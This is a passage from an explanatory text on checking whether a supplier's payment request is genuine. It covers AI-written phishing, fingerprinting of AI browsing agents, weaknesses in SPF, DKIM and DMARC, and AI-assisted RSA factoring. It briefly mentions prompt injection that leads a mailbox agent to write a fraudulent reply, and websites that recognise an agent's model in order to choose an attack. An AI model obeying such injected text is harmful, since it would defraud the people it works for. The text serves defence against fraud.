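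Rauhut (2015) ran the opposite test with 200 people in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, paying inspectors more for catching thieves. The theory predicts that thefts will fall and inspections will stay the same. Thefts did fall, but inspections rose. In both experiments, people responded more to their own rewards and less to their opponents' than perfectly strategic players would.

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) offer an explanation that doesn't assume people reason badly. They simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy whichever of their peers did better. Crime can die out by chance in such a group, and a high penalty makes that more likely. However, penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also worked well, while middling ones worked worst. When inspectors were extremely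 scarce, the size of the penalty made no difference.

A receiver can reasonably expect stronger penalties to reduce imitation somewhat, even where Fearon's formula predicts no effect, and should not expect the share to be exactly 2.5%.

### Genuine senders who fail the check

Real checks sometimes reject genuine senders, although Fearon assumes for convenience that they never do. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a short training course and asked them to sort 146 invented workplace emails. The participants accepted 25.3% of the fraudulent emails and rejected 11.2% of the genuine ones. For emails about finance and supplier bills, the figures were 27.5% and 13.3%, though there were only eight emails of each kind. Participants were more likely to reject genuine emails with features such as links,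 urgent wording or an outside sender, all of which a real supplier's message may have.

Nearly half the emails in that study were fraudulent. If only 2.5% were, the same error rates would produce mostly false alarms. With 700 genuine suppliers and 18 imitators, Brightwell would reject about 78 of the suppliers and 13 of the imitators, so six in seven rejected senders would be genuine.

If a check wrongly rejects a genuine sender with probability *q*, and each mistake costs the receiver *m* in late deliveries and apologies, the threshold becomes (*d* + *qm*) / (*l*(1 − *p*) + *qm*). With *q* at 10% and *m* at £200, the share of imitators at which Brightwell should start checking rises from 2.5% to 4.9%.

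More careful checking may make people mistake genuine messages for fakes more often. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), people who had to inspect an email's links before opening them did 5% to 7% worse on genuine emails with links than people who didn't have to. The difference was not statistically significant, so the effect may be small or absent.

### Checkers who stop paying attention

The model also treats *p* as fixed, so it assumes a check works equally well whether attacks are rare or common. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. People find rare things harder to spot, so a filter that removes most attacks can leave staff worse at catching the rest.

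In the last row of the table, the penalty is £200 and imitation costs at most £40. If boredom raises *p* from one in five to one in three, an imitator certain to face a check expects to make £33, so anyone who can imitate for less than that tries. That is 250 of the 300 fraudsters, and those 250 make up 26% of apparent suppliers. Staff might then become more alert, since attacks would no longer be rare, and the number of imitators could fall again. Fearon found similar swings when he simulated a receiver that changes its checking rate in large steps.

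A receiver may not notice that its checks have got worse. Fearon points out that it is easy to overestimate one's ability to spot mimics, because a successful one usually leaves no trace. Participants in Winokur and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average when they were right and 70 when they were wrong, so lower confidence was only a weak sign of a mistake. Payment fraud is eventually discovered when the real supplier asks for its money, but by then Brightwell may have paid several more impostors.

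### One imitator, many attempts

Each fraudster in the example makes one attempt, but software can make thousands, which lowers the cost of each. If someone spends £400 on a convincing imitation of a supplier's agent and uses it 1,000 times, each attempt costs 40p.

This alone would not defeat Brightwell if every failed attempt still cost the fraudster £200. But if the fraudster's only punishment is losing a £200 account after 1,000 attempts, the penalty works out at 20p per attempt. Every attempt is then worth making, even against a check that catches four out of five.

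Ten such fraudsters would send 10,000 requests alongside the 700 genuine ones. Phoning every sender would cost £214,000, or about £306 for each genuine supplier, and 2,000 false requests would still get through. Brightwell would stop accepting changes of bank details by message long before it reached that point, and suppliers that really had changed banks would have to tell it another way. Fearon's receiver can't refuse every request like this, because it can only check a sender or let it in.

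Automatic checks are cheap enough to use at this volume. The online marketplace where attackers tried stolen passwords under a false agent name could not have phoned to check each visit, but every attempt failed. If a check costs a tenth of a penny and the other figures stay the same, it is worth making even when only one sender in 800,000 is an imitator. Software can test a password or a digital signature that cheaply, but Brightwell may still need the £20 phone call to find out whether a supplier has changed banks.

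## Writing style, personal detail and behaviour as evidence of identity

Before making a phone call, Brightwell can check the wording of the request, what the sender seems to know about Harrow, and how the sender's software behaves when it connects. These checks use information Brightwell already has and take almost no effort. They work only while producing the right wording, knowledge or behaviour would take an impostor too much effort.

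A well-tailored letter used to be some evidence that the sender was serious, because someone writing to ten thousand strangers could not tailor each letter. Language models have removed most of the effort, and economists have measured the effect on a job site that recorded both the letters and the time people spent on them.

### Job applications on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and each applicant names a price and writes a brief proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. It compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

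A language model graded each proposal on nine criteria. Five were specific to the job, such as whether the applicant had read the details, and four were general, such as grammar and relevant experience. The job-specific criteria counted double, and a worker who had sent almost the same text elsewhere scored zero on them. The maximum score was 18. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other. The site's click records also showed how long most applicants took to apply after opening a job post.

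Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half on a proposal. Those who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals, and the same worker scored higher on the applications that took more time. Employers valued tailoring enough that a score one standard deviation higher, or about three points, improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. They had good reason to value it, because among the workers they hired, those with higher scores more often finished the job with a five-star rating.

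In April 2023 the site added a button that writes the proposal for the applicant. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took applicants longer tended to score lower. In the last four months of the data, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher was worth only $15 more, and the scores no longer predicted who would do the job well.

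The proposals' scores varied more than before, but a high score no longer meant that the applicant had made an effort. The time an applicant spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it. They may have kept paying $15 for tailoring out of habit, much as employers in Spence's model keep a belief until experience corrects it.

### A simulated market without signals

Comparing the site before and after ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of losing the signal, because other things changed too. The average job, for instance, attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after it. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the earlier market in which, as in Spence's model, abler workers find it easier to produce a good signal. They estimated each worker's ability from bids and effort, then simulated the same market without written proposals.

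In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. They would still pay $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile than for one at the 20th, but they can no longer tell the two apart. Reputation and the other visible traits account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers therefore choose more on price, which hurts more able workers because they tend to have higher costs and can't bid as low.

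The 19% and 14% are estimates of what would happen if the signal disappeared completely. On the real site, it had lost much but not all of its value by 2024. The simulation also depends on the model's estimates of ability, which nobody observed directly.

### Employers turn to past work

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) looks more closely at the launch of the writing tool, using 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months of 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare workers who had access with workers who didn't. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised that measure by 1.3 standard deviations, and access helped workers who had previously written generic letters the most.

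An employer who likes an application usually starts a private chat before hiring. After the tool launched, the link between a well-tailored letter and getting a chat weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so workers who still wrote their own letters also got less credit for tailoring them. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring by about half, and those who had not by a little over a quarter.

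Employers gave more weight to workers' records instead. A worker's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews, became 22% more strongly linked to getting a chat. How reputation affected whom employers hired did not clearly change.

The two papers seem to disagree about how much harm this did:

| | Galdin and Silbert's simulation | Cui and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the signal | It disappears completely | It loses about half its link to chats |
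| Jobs filled | 1.5% fewer | No visible change |
| Wages | 5% lower | No visible change |
| Workers' overall gains | 4% lower | Not estimated |
| Employers' overall gains | Less than 1% higher | Not estimated |
| Ability of the workers hired | Lower | Not estimated |

Most of the difference comes from what each paper measures. Employers can fill just as many jobs while choosing weaker workers more often, and Cui and colleagues would not see this because they have no measure of ability. In the simulation, even losing the signal completely reduces the number of jobs filled by only 1.5%, which would be hard to see in a chart of weekly figures.

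The papers differ more on whether reputation can replace the letters. Cui and colleagues think work histories partly made up for the lost information, which would explain why hiring held steady. If Galdin and Silbert are right that visible traits explain only 3% of ability, reputation can't have made up for much. Cui and colleagues call their conclusions about welfare preliminary, since they cover only the first months on a site with unusually good records of past work. First-time job seekers and college applicants have less to show in place of a letter, and Northgate would have the same difficulty with Brightwell even if it were an honest firm.

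### Phishing, personal details and cloned voices

A freelancer who uses a language model to write a proposal may still do the job well. A phisher, by contrast, writes a false message to get the reader to open a link, reveal a password or pay money. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment with 9,000 people at a large university, in which emails that a language model wrote to look as if they came from inside the university worked as well as those by communications professionals.

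A more recent study, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), measured how personal detail in phishing emails affects people's willingness to click. The researchers showed 180 working adults in the United States AI-written emails with different amounts of workplace detail and collected 1,436 usable ratings. With each step up in personal detail, the odds that a participant said they would click rose by 28%. For example, if 30% said they would click at one level, about 35% would at the next. Emails from a named person who mentioned a coworker did better than emails from a department, although the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data. Among participants who said they would not click, fewer chose to report the email and more chose to delete it, which would give a company's security staff less warning of an attack.

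The participants knew the emails were simulated and only said what they intended to do, so the study can't show how often busy people at work would click. Researchers have ethical reasons not to test this on real targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asks volunteers to rate either AI-written or real phishing emails, mixed with harmless ones, instead of testing its emails on the people they describe. The evidence that personal detail makes an email more convincing is therefore better than the evidence on how many more people it would fool.

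The message asking Brightwell for £48,000 had the right invoice number and amount. These details show only that the sender has seen the invoice or got the information from someone who has. A thief who breaks into one mailbox may find years of such details, and a language model can pick out the useful ones. An AI agent's memory of earlier conversations is no safer as proof, because it is usually a file that someone can copy.

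Recognising a voice used to be a stronger check, but software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording. If someone who sounds like Harrow's bookkeeper calls Brightwell, the voice is weak evidence of who is calling. Brightwell's £20 phone call is a better check because Brightwell calls a number it already has, so an impostor would have to get control of Harrow's phone line as well as copy the voice. An artificial-sounding voice doesn't prove fraud, since Harrow's real agent may use one.

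### Recognising agents by their behaviour

Software also reveals information unintentionally. When an agent visits a website, the site can record *network traits*, such as the agent's internet address and the encryption methods its software offers when it connects. It can also record *browser traits*, such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores, and *interaction traits*, meaning how the agent types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Several research teams tested in 2026 how well these cues identify an agent.

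In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked a flight, went shopping and posted on a forum. The students moved the mouse across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Several agents filled in a whole text box at once, and ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents, each run 30 times, with 30 people and three older kinds of web crawler. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) excluded interaction traits and tested what a site can learn from a single visit, using 1,370 visits by people, AI agents and older automation tools. Both studies trained a program on labelled visits, then tested whether it could identify who or what had made other visits.

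| Traits used | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Not tested | 77% to 86% | 81% |
| Browser | 82% | 82% | 93% |
| Interaction | 99.9% | 100% | Not tested |
| All combined | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The figures for Kang and Fayolle are the share of visits the program classified correctly. Wang and colleagues' figures are F1 scores, which fall when the program misses an agent's visits or attributes someone else's visits to that agent.

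Some of these cues appear quickly. In Kang and colleagues' test, the program scored above 60% after only three requests to the site. In Wang and colleagues' test, the combined score levelled off after about a minute. Their program recognised all seven agents, while the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a large web security company, fully blocked only one. The comparison favours their program because it had trained on those same seven agents.

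Even the lowest error rate that Fayolle and colleagues achieved, 0.7%, would matter on a busy site. Over 281,627 agent visits, the number Cequence examined, it would mean about 2,000 mistakes. The rate would probably be higher outside the laboratory, where visitors use many more kinds of computer and do many more kinds of task.

### New tasks and new agents

Wang and colleagues tested this by training their program on two of the three tasks and trying it on the third. The score from interaction traits alone fell from 99.9% to between 63% and 80%, depending on the task. With browser traits added, it stayed between 93% and 97%. How an agent fills in a flight booking is apparently a poor guide to how it will behave in a shop, but it often runs on the same kind of computer for both tasks.

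None of these three tests shows that a site could recognise an agent it had never seen. Wang and colleagues did not design their program for this, and Kang and colleagues did not test new agents or later versions of the ones they had studied.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a program to identify which of 14 language models was controlling a browser from its actions on Wikipedia and Amazon. When the training covered all 14, the score for the easiest model to identify reached 96% on one task and the score for the hardest fell to 45%. Guessing would score about 7%. They then left each model out of the training in turn and measured how well the program could distinguish its visits from those of familiar models, on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. Most models scored above 60%, and the best score was 84%. The model that had been easiest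 to identify when it was included in the training scored below 50% on three of the four tasks, because the program misidentified it as one of the others.

The program also depended on the *harness*, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on one harness and tested on another, the results were close to guesswork. Training on both brought the score back to 74–81%. A company that changes its agent's harness could therefore make the agent unrecognisable without meaning to.

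Even perfect recognition would answer only one of Brightwell's four questions: what software the agent is. If Harrow's agent is a commercial product, a fraudster can subscribe to it too, and the fraudster's copy will type and scroll the same way. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat two agents as one if they shared the same underlying system and way of making decisions. Most of this research is meant to help websites tell agents from people, but an imitator of Harrow's agent doesn't need to pass as human. The habits that reveal it as an agent may even help it pass Brightwell's check.

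### Why these cues wear out

Some cues disappear through ordinary updates. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during a four-month study, and Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent's browser traits shifted during data collection.

Other signs disappear because receivers start to use them. Suppose 1% of the requests to change bank details that Brightwell receives are false. In the earlier example with £1,000 invoices, a £20 phone call was worth making only if more than 2.5% of requests were false, so Brightwell would call nobody. Now suppose it notices an odd pattern of behaviour in 40% of false requests and 5% of genuine ones. About 7.5% of requests with the pattern are false, so Brightwell should phone those senders.

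Once Brightwell starts phoning suppliers whose agents show the pattern, fraudsters whose software shows it will fail more often. Some will work out why and change the software, and others will give up, so a growing share of false requests will come from software without the pattern. When the pattern appears in fewer than about 13% of false requests, the calls are no longer worth making, because nearly all the suppliers Brightwell phones will be honest ones whose agents happen to show it.

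Honest operators may also want to remove such cues. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious website could recognise the model behind a visiting agent and choose an attack known to work on that model. If an operator makes its agent harder to recognise for this reason, honest websites also lose a cue they were using.

A receiver can try to keep up with changes in agents' behaviour by retraining the program that identifies them. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a program trained on old behaviour became much less accurate when the behaviour changed, but training it on the new behaviour mostly restored its accuracy. On one shopping task, giving the agents different instructions cut the program's score from 92% to 44%, and retraining raised it to 96%. The researchers could retrain quickly because they ran the agents themselves and knew which model had made each visit. Brightwell would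 have to wait for each fraud to be discovered.

Fayolle and colleagues think copying every trait at once is hard for now, and Kang and colleagues expect it to be expensive, though the latter have not tested their method against anyone trying to do it. If they are right, behaviour could be a useful early warning, especially while fraudsters don't know which traits a receiver is watching. But if Brightwell keeps its list of suspicious traits secret, an honest supplier that it wrongly flags can't find out what to fix. The method for checking a digital signature can be public, because knowing it doesn't help a forger who lacks the key.

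## What email authentication proves and what it leaves open

For about twenty years, email servers have checked senders' domain names and fraudsters have looked for ways around the checks. The same checks apply when an AI agent sends the email.

Email authentication deals with a weakness in the original email system of the 1980s, which lets a sender put any address on a message. An email carries two sender addresses, which Länge, Ballreich and colleagues distinguish in *From Matrix to Metrics*. The sending mail server gives the *envelope address* to the receiving server, and error messages go to that address. The *From address* is part of the message, and most readers see only this one. The two can differ for honest reasons, for instance when an outside firm sends a shop's newsletters and collects the undeliverable ones.

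Suppose Brightwell's mail server receives two emails, both with the From address accounts@harrowvalves.example. One is Harrow's real invoice, sent from Harrow's own server. The other comes from a fraudster's server and asks Brightwell to pay the £48,000 into a new account.

### SPF: which servers may send

With the *Sender Policy Framework* (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. Harrow's list is a line of text in the public directory of domain names:

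`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:ledgerline.example -all`

After the version number, the line permits one network address, which belongs to Harrow's server. It then permits every server on Ledgerline's list, because Ledgerline's invoicing agent also sends email for Harrow. The ending, `-all`, means no other server has permission.

Brightwell's server looks up the list for the domain on the envelope and checks whether the server contacting it is listed. Harrow's invoice passes. The fraudster's email fails if its envelope also uses Harrow's domain. But the fraudster can put their own domain on the envelope, such as quickpost.example, and publish an SPF record that permits their server. SPF doesn't check the From address, so the email passes even though the reader still sees Harrow's name there.

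Some lists are also far too long. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) examined 12 million domains in 2023 and found that 34.7% let more than 100,000 network addresses send email for them. A case study in the paper showed that such lists make forgery easier. Harrow's `include` carries a similar risk because Ledgerline has several thousand customers. If Ledgerline doesn't stop one customer from using another's name, a fraudster with a Ledgerline account can send email that passes SPF as Harrow's.

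### DKIM: a signature on the message

*DomainKeys Identified Mail* (DKIM) adds a digital signature. Harrow's server calculates it from the body of the email and some of its header lines, including the From address, and attaches the result:

`DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=harrowvalves.example; s=nov26; h=from:to:subject:date; bh=…; b=…`

Here `d` is the domain that signs, `s` identifies which of its keys to use, and `h` lists the header lines that the signature covers. The last two parts are a hash of the body and the signature. Brightwell's server fetches Harrow's public key from the directory, under the name nov26._domainkey.harrowvalves.example, and uses it to check the signature.

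The fraudster can't sign with Harrow's key but can send the email unsigned. Länge and colleagues point out that a receiver relying on DKIM alone can't tell whether an unsigned email is forged or comes from a domain that doesn't sign. The fraudster can also sign with a key for quickpost.example, and that signature will be valid.

### DMARC: the name the reader sees

*Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance* (DMARC) deals with both problems. An email passes DMARC only if it passes SPF or DKIM for the same domain that appears in the From address. One of the two is enough. Harrow also publishes an instruction for emails that fail:

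`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@harrowvalves.example`

Harrow can set the policy, `p`, to `none` to ask receivers to take no action, `quarantine` to ask them to treat the email as spam, or `reject` to ask them to refuse it. The `rua` address receives reports, so Harrow can find out that someone is using its name.

The fraudster's email passes SPF and DKIM for quickpost.example, but its From address uses harrowvalves.example, so it fails DMARC and Brightwell's server refuses it. If Harrow's DMARC policy were `none`, as it is for many domains, the forgery could still reach the accounts department.

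Harrow can accidentally leave a gap through `sp`, an optional setting that gives subdomains a separate policy. Länge and colleagues explain that if Harrow sets `p=reject` but `sp=none`, an attacker can send from an invented subdomain, such as billing.harrowvalves.example.

### Genuine email that fails

Suppose an old Brightwell address automatically forwards Harrow's invoice to a new mailbox. The email arrives from the forwarding server, which is not on Harrow's list, so SPF fails. The signature still verifies because the text hasn't changed. Mailing lists often add a footer, which breaks the signature, and put their own domain on the envelope, so SPF passes for the list's domain instead of the sender's.

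Wong (2005), who combined several earlier proposals into SPF, recommended using a server list and a signature together because each works where the other tends to fail. An email that goes through a forwarder and a mailing list may still fail both checks. He predicted that spammers would emphasize such cases to persuade people that receivers could never safely reject an email for failing authentication.

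Genuine email from an agent run by an outside company can also fail DMARC. DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC* lists invoicing tools among the services that put a customer's name in the From address but use their own domain for the envelope and signature. If Ledgerline did this, Harrow's genuine invoices would pass SPF and DKIM for ledgerline.example but fail DMARC, just like the fraudster's email. Wong complained in 2005 that outsourced mailings looked almost the same as phishing, and he advised firms to give the outside company a subdomain, which here might be ledgerline.harrowvalves.example. Harrow could then stop Ledgerline from using its name by deleting that subdomain's records.

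Forwarding can also let forgeries in. Some companies route incoming email through an outside filtering service before it reaches their main mail server. Cloudflare (2026) warns that the main server may trust everything from the filter without rechecking the original sender, making a forged email look like an internal one.

### What a pass proves

| Email | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow's invoice, sent directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
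| Forgery with Harrow's name on the envelope | Fail | Unsigned | Fail |
| Forgery with quickpost.example on the envelope and signature | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Harrow's invoice after automatic forwarding | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Harrow's invoice after a mailing list adds a footer | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fraudster's email from harrow-valves.example | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fraudster's email from Harrow's hijacked mailbox | Pass | Pass | Pass |

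A DMARC pass is good evidence that the email came from someone who controls the domain in the From address, or from someone the owner allowed to use the domain's servers or keys. It isn't evidence that the sender is honest, and the last two rows look exactly like the first.

The domain is also the only part of the From line that DMARC checks. Email programs usually show a *display name* next to the address, and many phone apps show only the display name. The sender can set it to anything, so an email from quickpost.example can pass DMARC and appear in the inbox as "Harrow Valves Accounts". The part of the address before the @ sign is equally unreliable. Anyone can open an account at a free email provider with "harrowvalves" in the address, and the email will pass because it does come from that provider.

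Cloudflare counted $123 million in explicit attempts to steal money by email in 2025, the vast majority of it by impersonating someone's name. The average request was about $49,000. Cloudflare suspects that fraudsters choose such amounts because they are worth stealing but may not need a senior manager's approval.

A fraudster with access to a *hijacked mailbox* can also reply within an existing conversation. Harrow's server signs whatever a logged-in user sends, so the new bank details arrive with a valid signature in a thread containing months of real correspondence. Cloudflare says it stopped one such attempt that would have cost a client $5.5 million. If an AI agent has access to the mailbox, attackers may also use prompt injection to make it write the fraudulent reply.

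### Lookalike names

Email from a lookalike domain such as harrow-valves.example passes all three checks, because its owner can publish an SPF list, a signing key and a strict DMARC policy for it.

Harrow would struggle to buy all the lookalikes first, because replacing a single letter of "harrowvalves" with another gives 300 possible names, before counting hyphens, missing letters and other endings. Domain names can also contain letters from other alphabets, some of which look identical to Latin ones.

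Software can handle this better than people can. If Brightwell has Harrow's domain on file, a simple program can compare it with the sender's domain character by character and will always detect the hyphen. A language model used to judge whether the email seems to come from Harrow might miss it, so Brightwell's agent should use ordinary code for the comparison.

### Replayed signatures

A DKIM signature covers the message but not the envelope, which determines where the email goes, so anyone with a signed email can send exact copies to a million other people with the signature still valid. A spammer can open an account with a respected provider, send one advertisement to their own address, and then distribute the signed copy. The copies come from the spammer's server and fail SPF for the provider's domain, but they still pass DMARC, which requires only SPF or DKIM to pass.

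Replay does little to help an attacker redirect Harrow's payment, because changing the account number would break the signature. But if Harrow's agent acts on every valid email it receives, a copy of Brightwell's order for 50 pumps might make it send another 50. DKIM lets the signer set an expiry time, but a copy can arrive before then, so the agent should also check whether it has already handled that order number.

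### Spammers who authenticate

Wong expected spammers to adopt authentication. In his July 2005 white paper, he gave them mock advice to buy their own domains, publish SPF records and sign their email. He also suggested leaving a new domain mostly unused for a while so that it looks more respectable.

Spammers were apparently already using email authentication by June 2005. The security company MX Logic sampled 17.7 million messages in one week that month. According to LWN's *Spammers Most Likely Users Of E-Mail Authentication* (2005), 9% came from domains with SPF records, and 84% of those, or about 1.3 million messages, were spam.

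These figures don't show that an SPF record was a sign of spam, because they don't include the spam rate for the other 91%. If that rate was also 84%, a message from a domain with a record was no more or less likely to be spam. A message claiming to be from such a domain also may not have passed SPF. One LWN reader mentioned getting a lot of spam with Yahoo addresses that did not come from Yahoo. Another reported that the spam that passed SPF came from accounts at big providers such as Hotmail.

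Security Magazine reported in August 2024 that 62% of 17.8 million phishing emails detected by the security company Darktrace had passed DMARC. More than half got past all the other security measures in place.

### How security companies get their samples

Darktrace could count only the phishing emails that its software received and recognised. If a customer's email provider has already refused most of the forgeries, an unusually high share of the remaining phishing emails will pass DMARC.

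Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 phishing emails, of which 300 pass DMARC and 700 fail. If the provider rejects 80% of the emails that fail and none that pass, 440 remain. The 300 that pass make up 68% of those, although they were 30% of what the fraudsters sent. The 62% figure therefore can't show what share of all phishing passes DMARC, but it does show that a great deal of phishing passes. Darktrace also has a commercial interest in the figure, because it sells protection against phishing that other filters miss.

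Of 450 million emails that Cloudflare screened for its latest figures, about 43% failed SPF, 44% had no valid DKIM signature and 46% failed DMARC. Cloudflare doesn't explain how it selected the emails or say how many of the failures were malicious, so the figures don't show how often malicious emails fail authentication. DMARCPulse argues that a large share of the failures were genuine emails that failed because of forwarding or a badly configured service. It sells tools for fixing such problems, so it too has a reason to favour this explanation.

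Suppose 62% of fraudulent emails and 90% of genuine ones pass DMARC, and 2.5% of requests to change bank details are fraudulent. Then 1.7% of the requests that pass would be fraudulent, compared with 8.9% of those that fail. A failure is therefore a useful warning, but a pass lowers Brightwell's risk only slightly, from 2.5% to 1.7%. If fraudsters learned to pass as often as genuine senders do, the result wouldn't help Brightwell tell fraudulent requests from genuine ones.

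### The defenders' reply

These figures are consistent with Wong's argument. He wrote that all senders can authenticate themselves and that "Spammers will too", so he concluded that authentication was not enough by itself.

Wong described every plan against spam as asking senders to do some task X, which should be hard for spammers and easy for everyone else. This is close to the separating condition. Authentication alone doesn't meet it, since a spammer can publish an SPF record as easily as Harrow can. Wong's X was authentication plus reputation. Once senders can no longer send under other people's names, receivers can keep a record of what is sent under each name, and a spammer has to build a good record or keep buying new names.

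Stopping forgery also helps the people whose names spammers had been using. Several LWN readers were receiving error messages for spam they had never sent, and one welcomed the news about SPF because it meant spammers now had to use their own names.

Critics replied that names are too easy to get for this to work. Techdirt's *Spammers Continue To Be The Biggest (By Far) Supporters Of Email Authentication* doubted that authenticated spammers were any easier to track down, because they could trick the system or send from other people's infected computers. Wong himself cited reports that spammers were registering over a thousand domains a week. He answered that receivers should eventually accept only senders with a good reputation, instead of trying to list all the bad ones. That would hurt honest newcomers, who have no reputation yet.

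The defenders' case is strongest when Brightwell already knows the supplier, because DMARC stops strangers from putting Harrow's domain in the From address to exploit Harrow's good record.

### Breaking the signature itself

DKIM is useful only if nobody can sign as Harrow without Harrow's secret key. Most DKIM signatures use RSA. An RSA public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that number, meaning find the two primes, can calculate the secret key.

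Longer RSA keys are harder to break. Since 2018 the DKIM standard has required receivers to ignore RSA keys shorter than 1,024 bits and recommended that senders use at least 2,048 bits. Keys of 1,024 bits are still valid, and some domain owners keep them because a 2,048-bit key doesn't fit into a single text string in a DNS record.

AI has recently made factoring easier to carry out. On 3 September 2026, a team at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) test number, using software that its coding agent, Devin, built and ran. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), this took about three weeks and $400,000 of computing. Later that month, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit number in ten days (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*,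 2026). Both used a known method, so the AI saved engineering time but did not make the mathematics easier.

The *Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key would now cost about $30 million, and that factoring a 2,048-bit key is about a hundred billion times beyond the reach of ordinary computers. Nobody would spend $30 million to redirect one £48,000 payment when a lookalike domain costs a few pounds. A large bank's email-signing key might be worth the money, but the bank can replace it at any time, which would waste the attacker's work.

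### Google DeepMind's results on 1,024-bit keys

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two further results on 1,024-bit RSA that its AI agents had produced with human cryptographers. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes both.

One is a way to forge a signature with less computing and without finding the secret key. The attacker has the victim's device sign about 4 billion pieces of data the attacker has chosen, and can then calculate a valid signature on something the device never signed. DeepMind's agents cut the computing needed for one forgery from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391 years, and finished in just over three days using up to 300,000 cores. They tested the attack on a software imitation of a signing device, not on a system in use.

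The attack doesn't work if the device calculates the hash of each message itself. Mail servers do this when they sign with DKIM, so the attack doesn't let an outsider forge Harrow's emails, even if Harrow has a 1,024-bit key. The attack threatens older signing devices that accept data directly from their users.

The other result could affect DKIM because it concerns factoring many keys at once. Preparation would cost about as much as breaking one key, and each key after that would be about 30 times cheaper to break. If one key costs $30 million, a hundred would cost about $130 million, or $1.3 million each. This saving is a mathematical estimate, and nobody has yet built the attack. The attack would still cost far too much for invoice fraud, but it gives owners of valuable domains another reason to replace 1,024-bit keys. Longer keys are a simple remedy, since neither result breaks RSA at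 2,048 bits or more (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

### The December 2026 statement and post-quantum signatures

It is less clear what a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December means for email. According to the text Anthropic (2026) published, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect either kind of signature that DKIM allows, RSA or elliptic-curve.

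OpenAI and Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research poses no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes this as a strong hint that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. A month earlier, *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) noted that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated a break of 2,048-bit RSA.

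The weaknesses don't affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which rely on different mathematics. NIST developed them because a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Three days before the two announced this plan, they and six other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, backed the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

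The label "post-quantum" does not guarantee security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was only a candidate, and the attack did not affect any system in use.

Post-quantum signatures will be awkward for email because the signatures and their keys are large. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, the public key is 1,312 bytes, compared with 256 for the modulus of a 2,048-bit RSA key. Domain owners would have to fit these keys into DNS, which was designed for short records, and every receiver would need new software to check the signatures.

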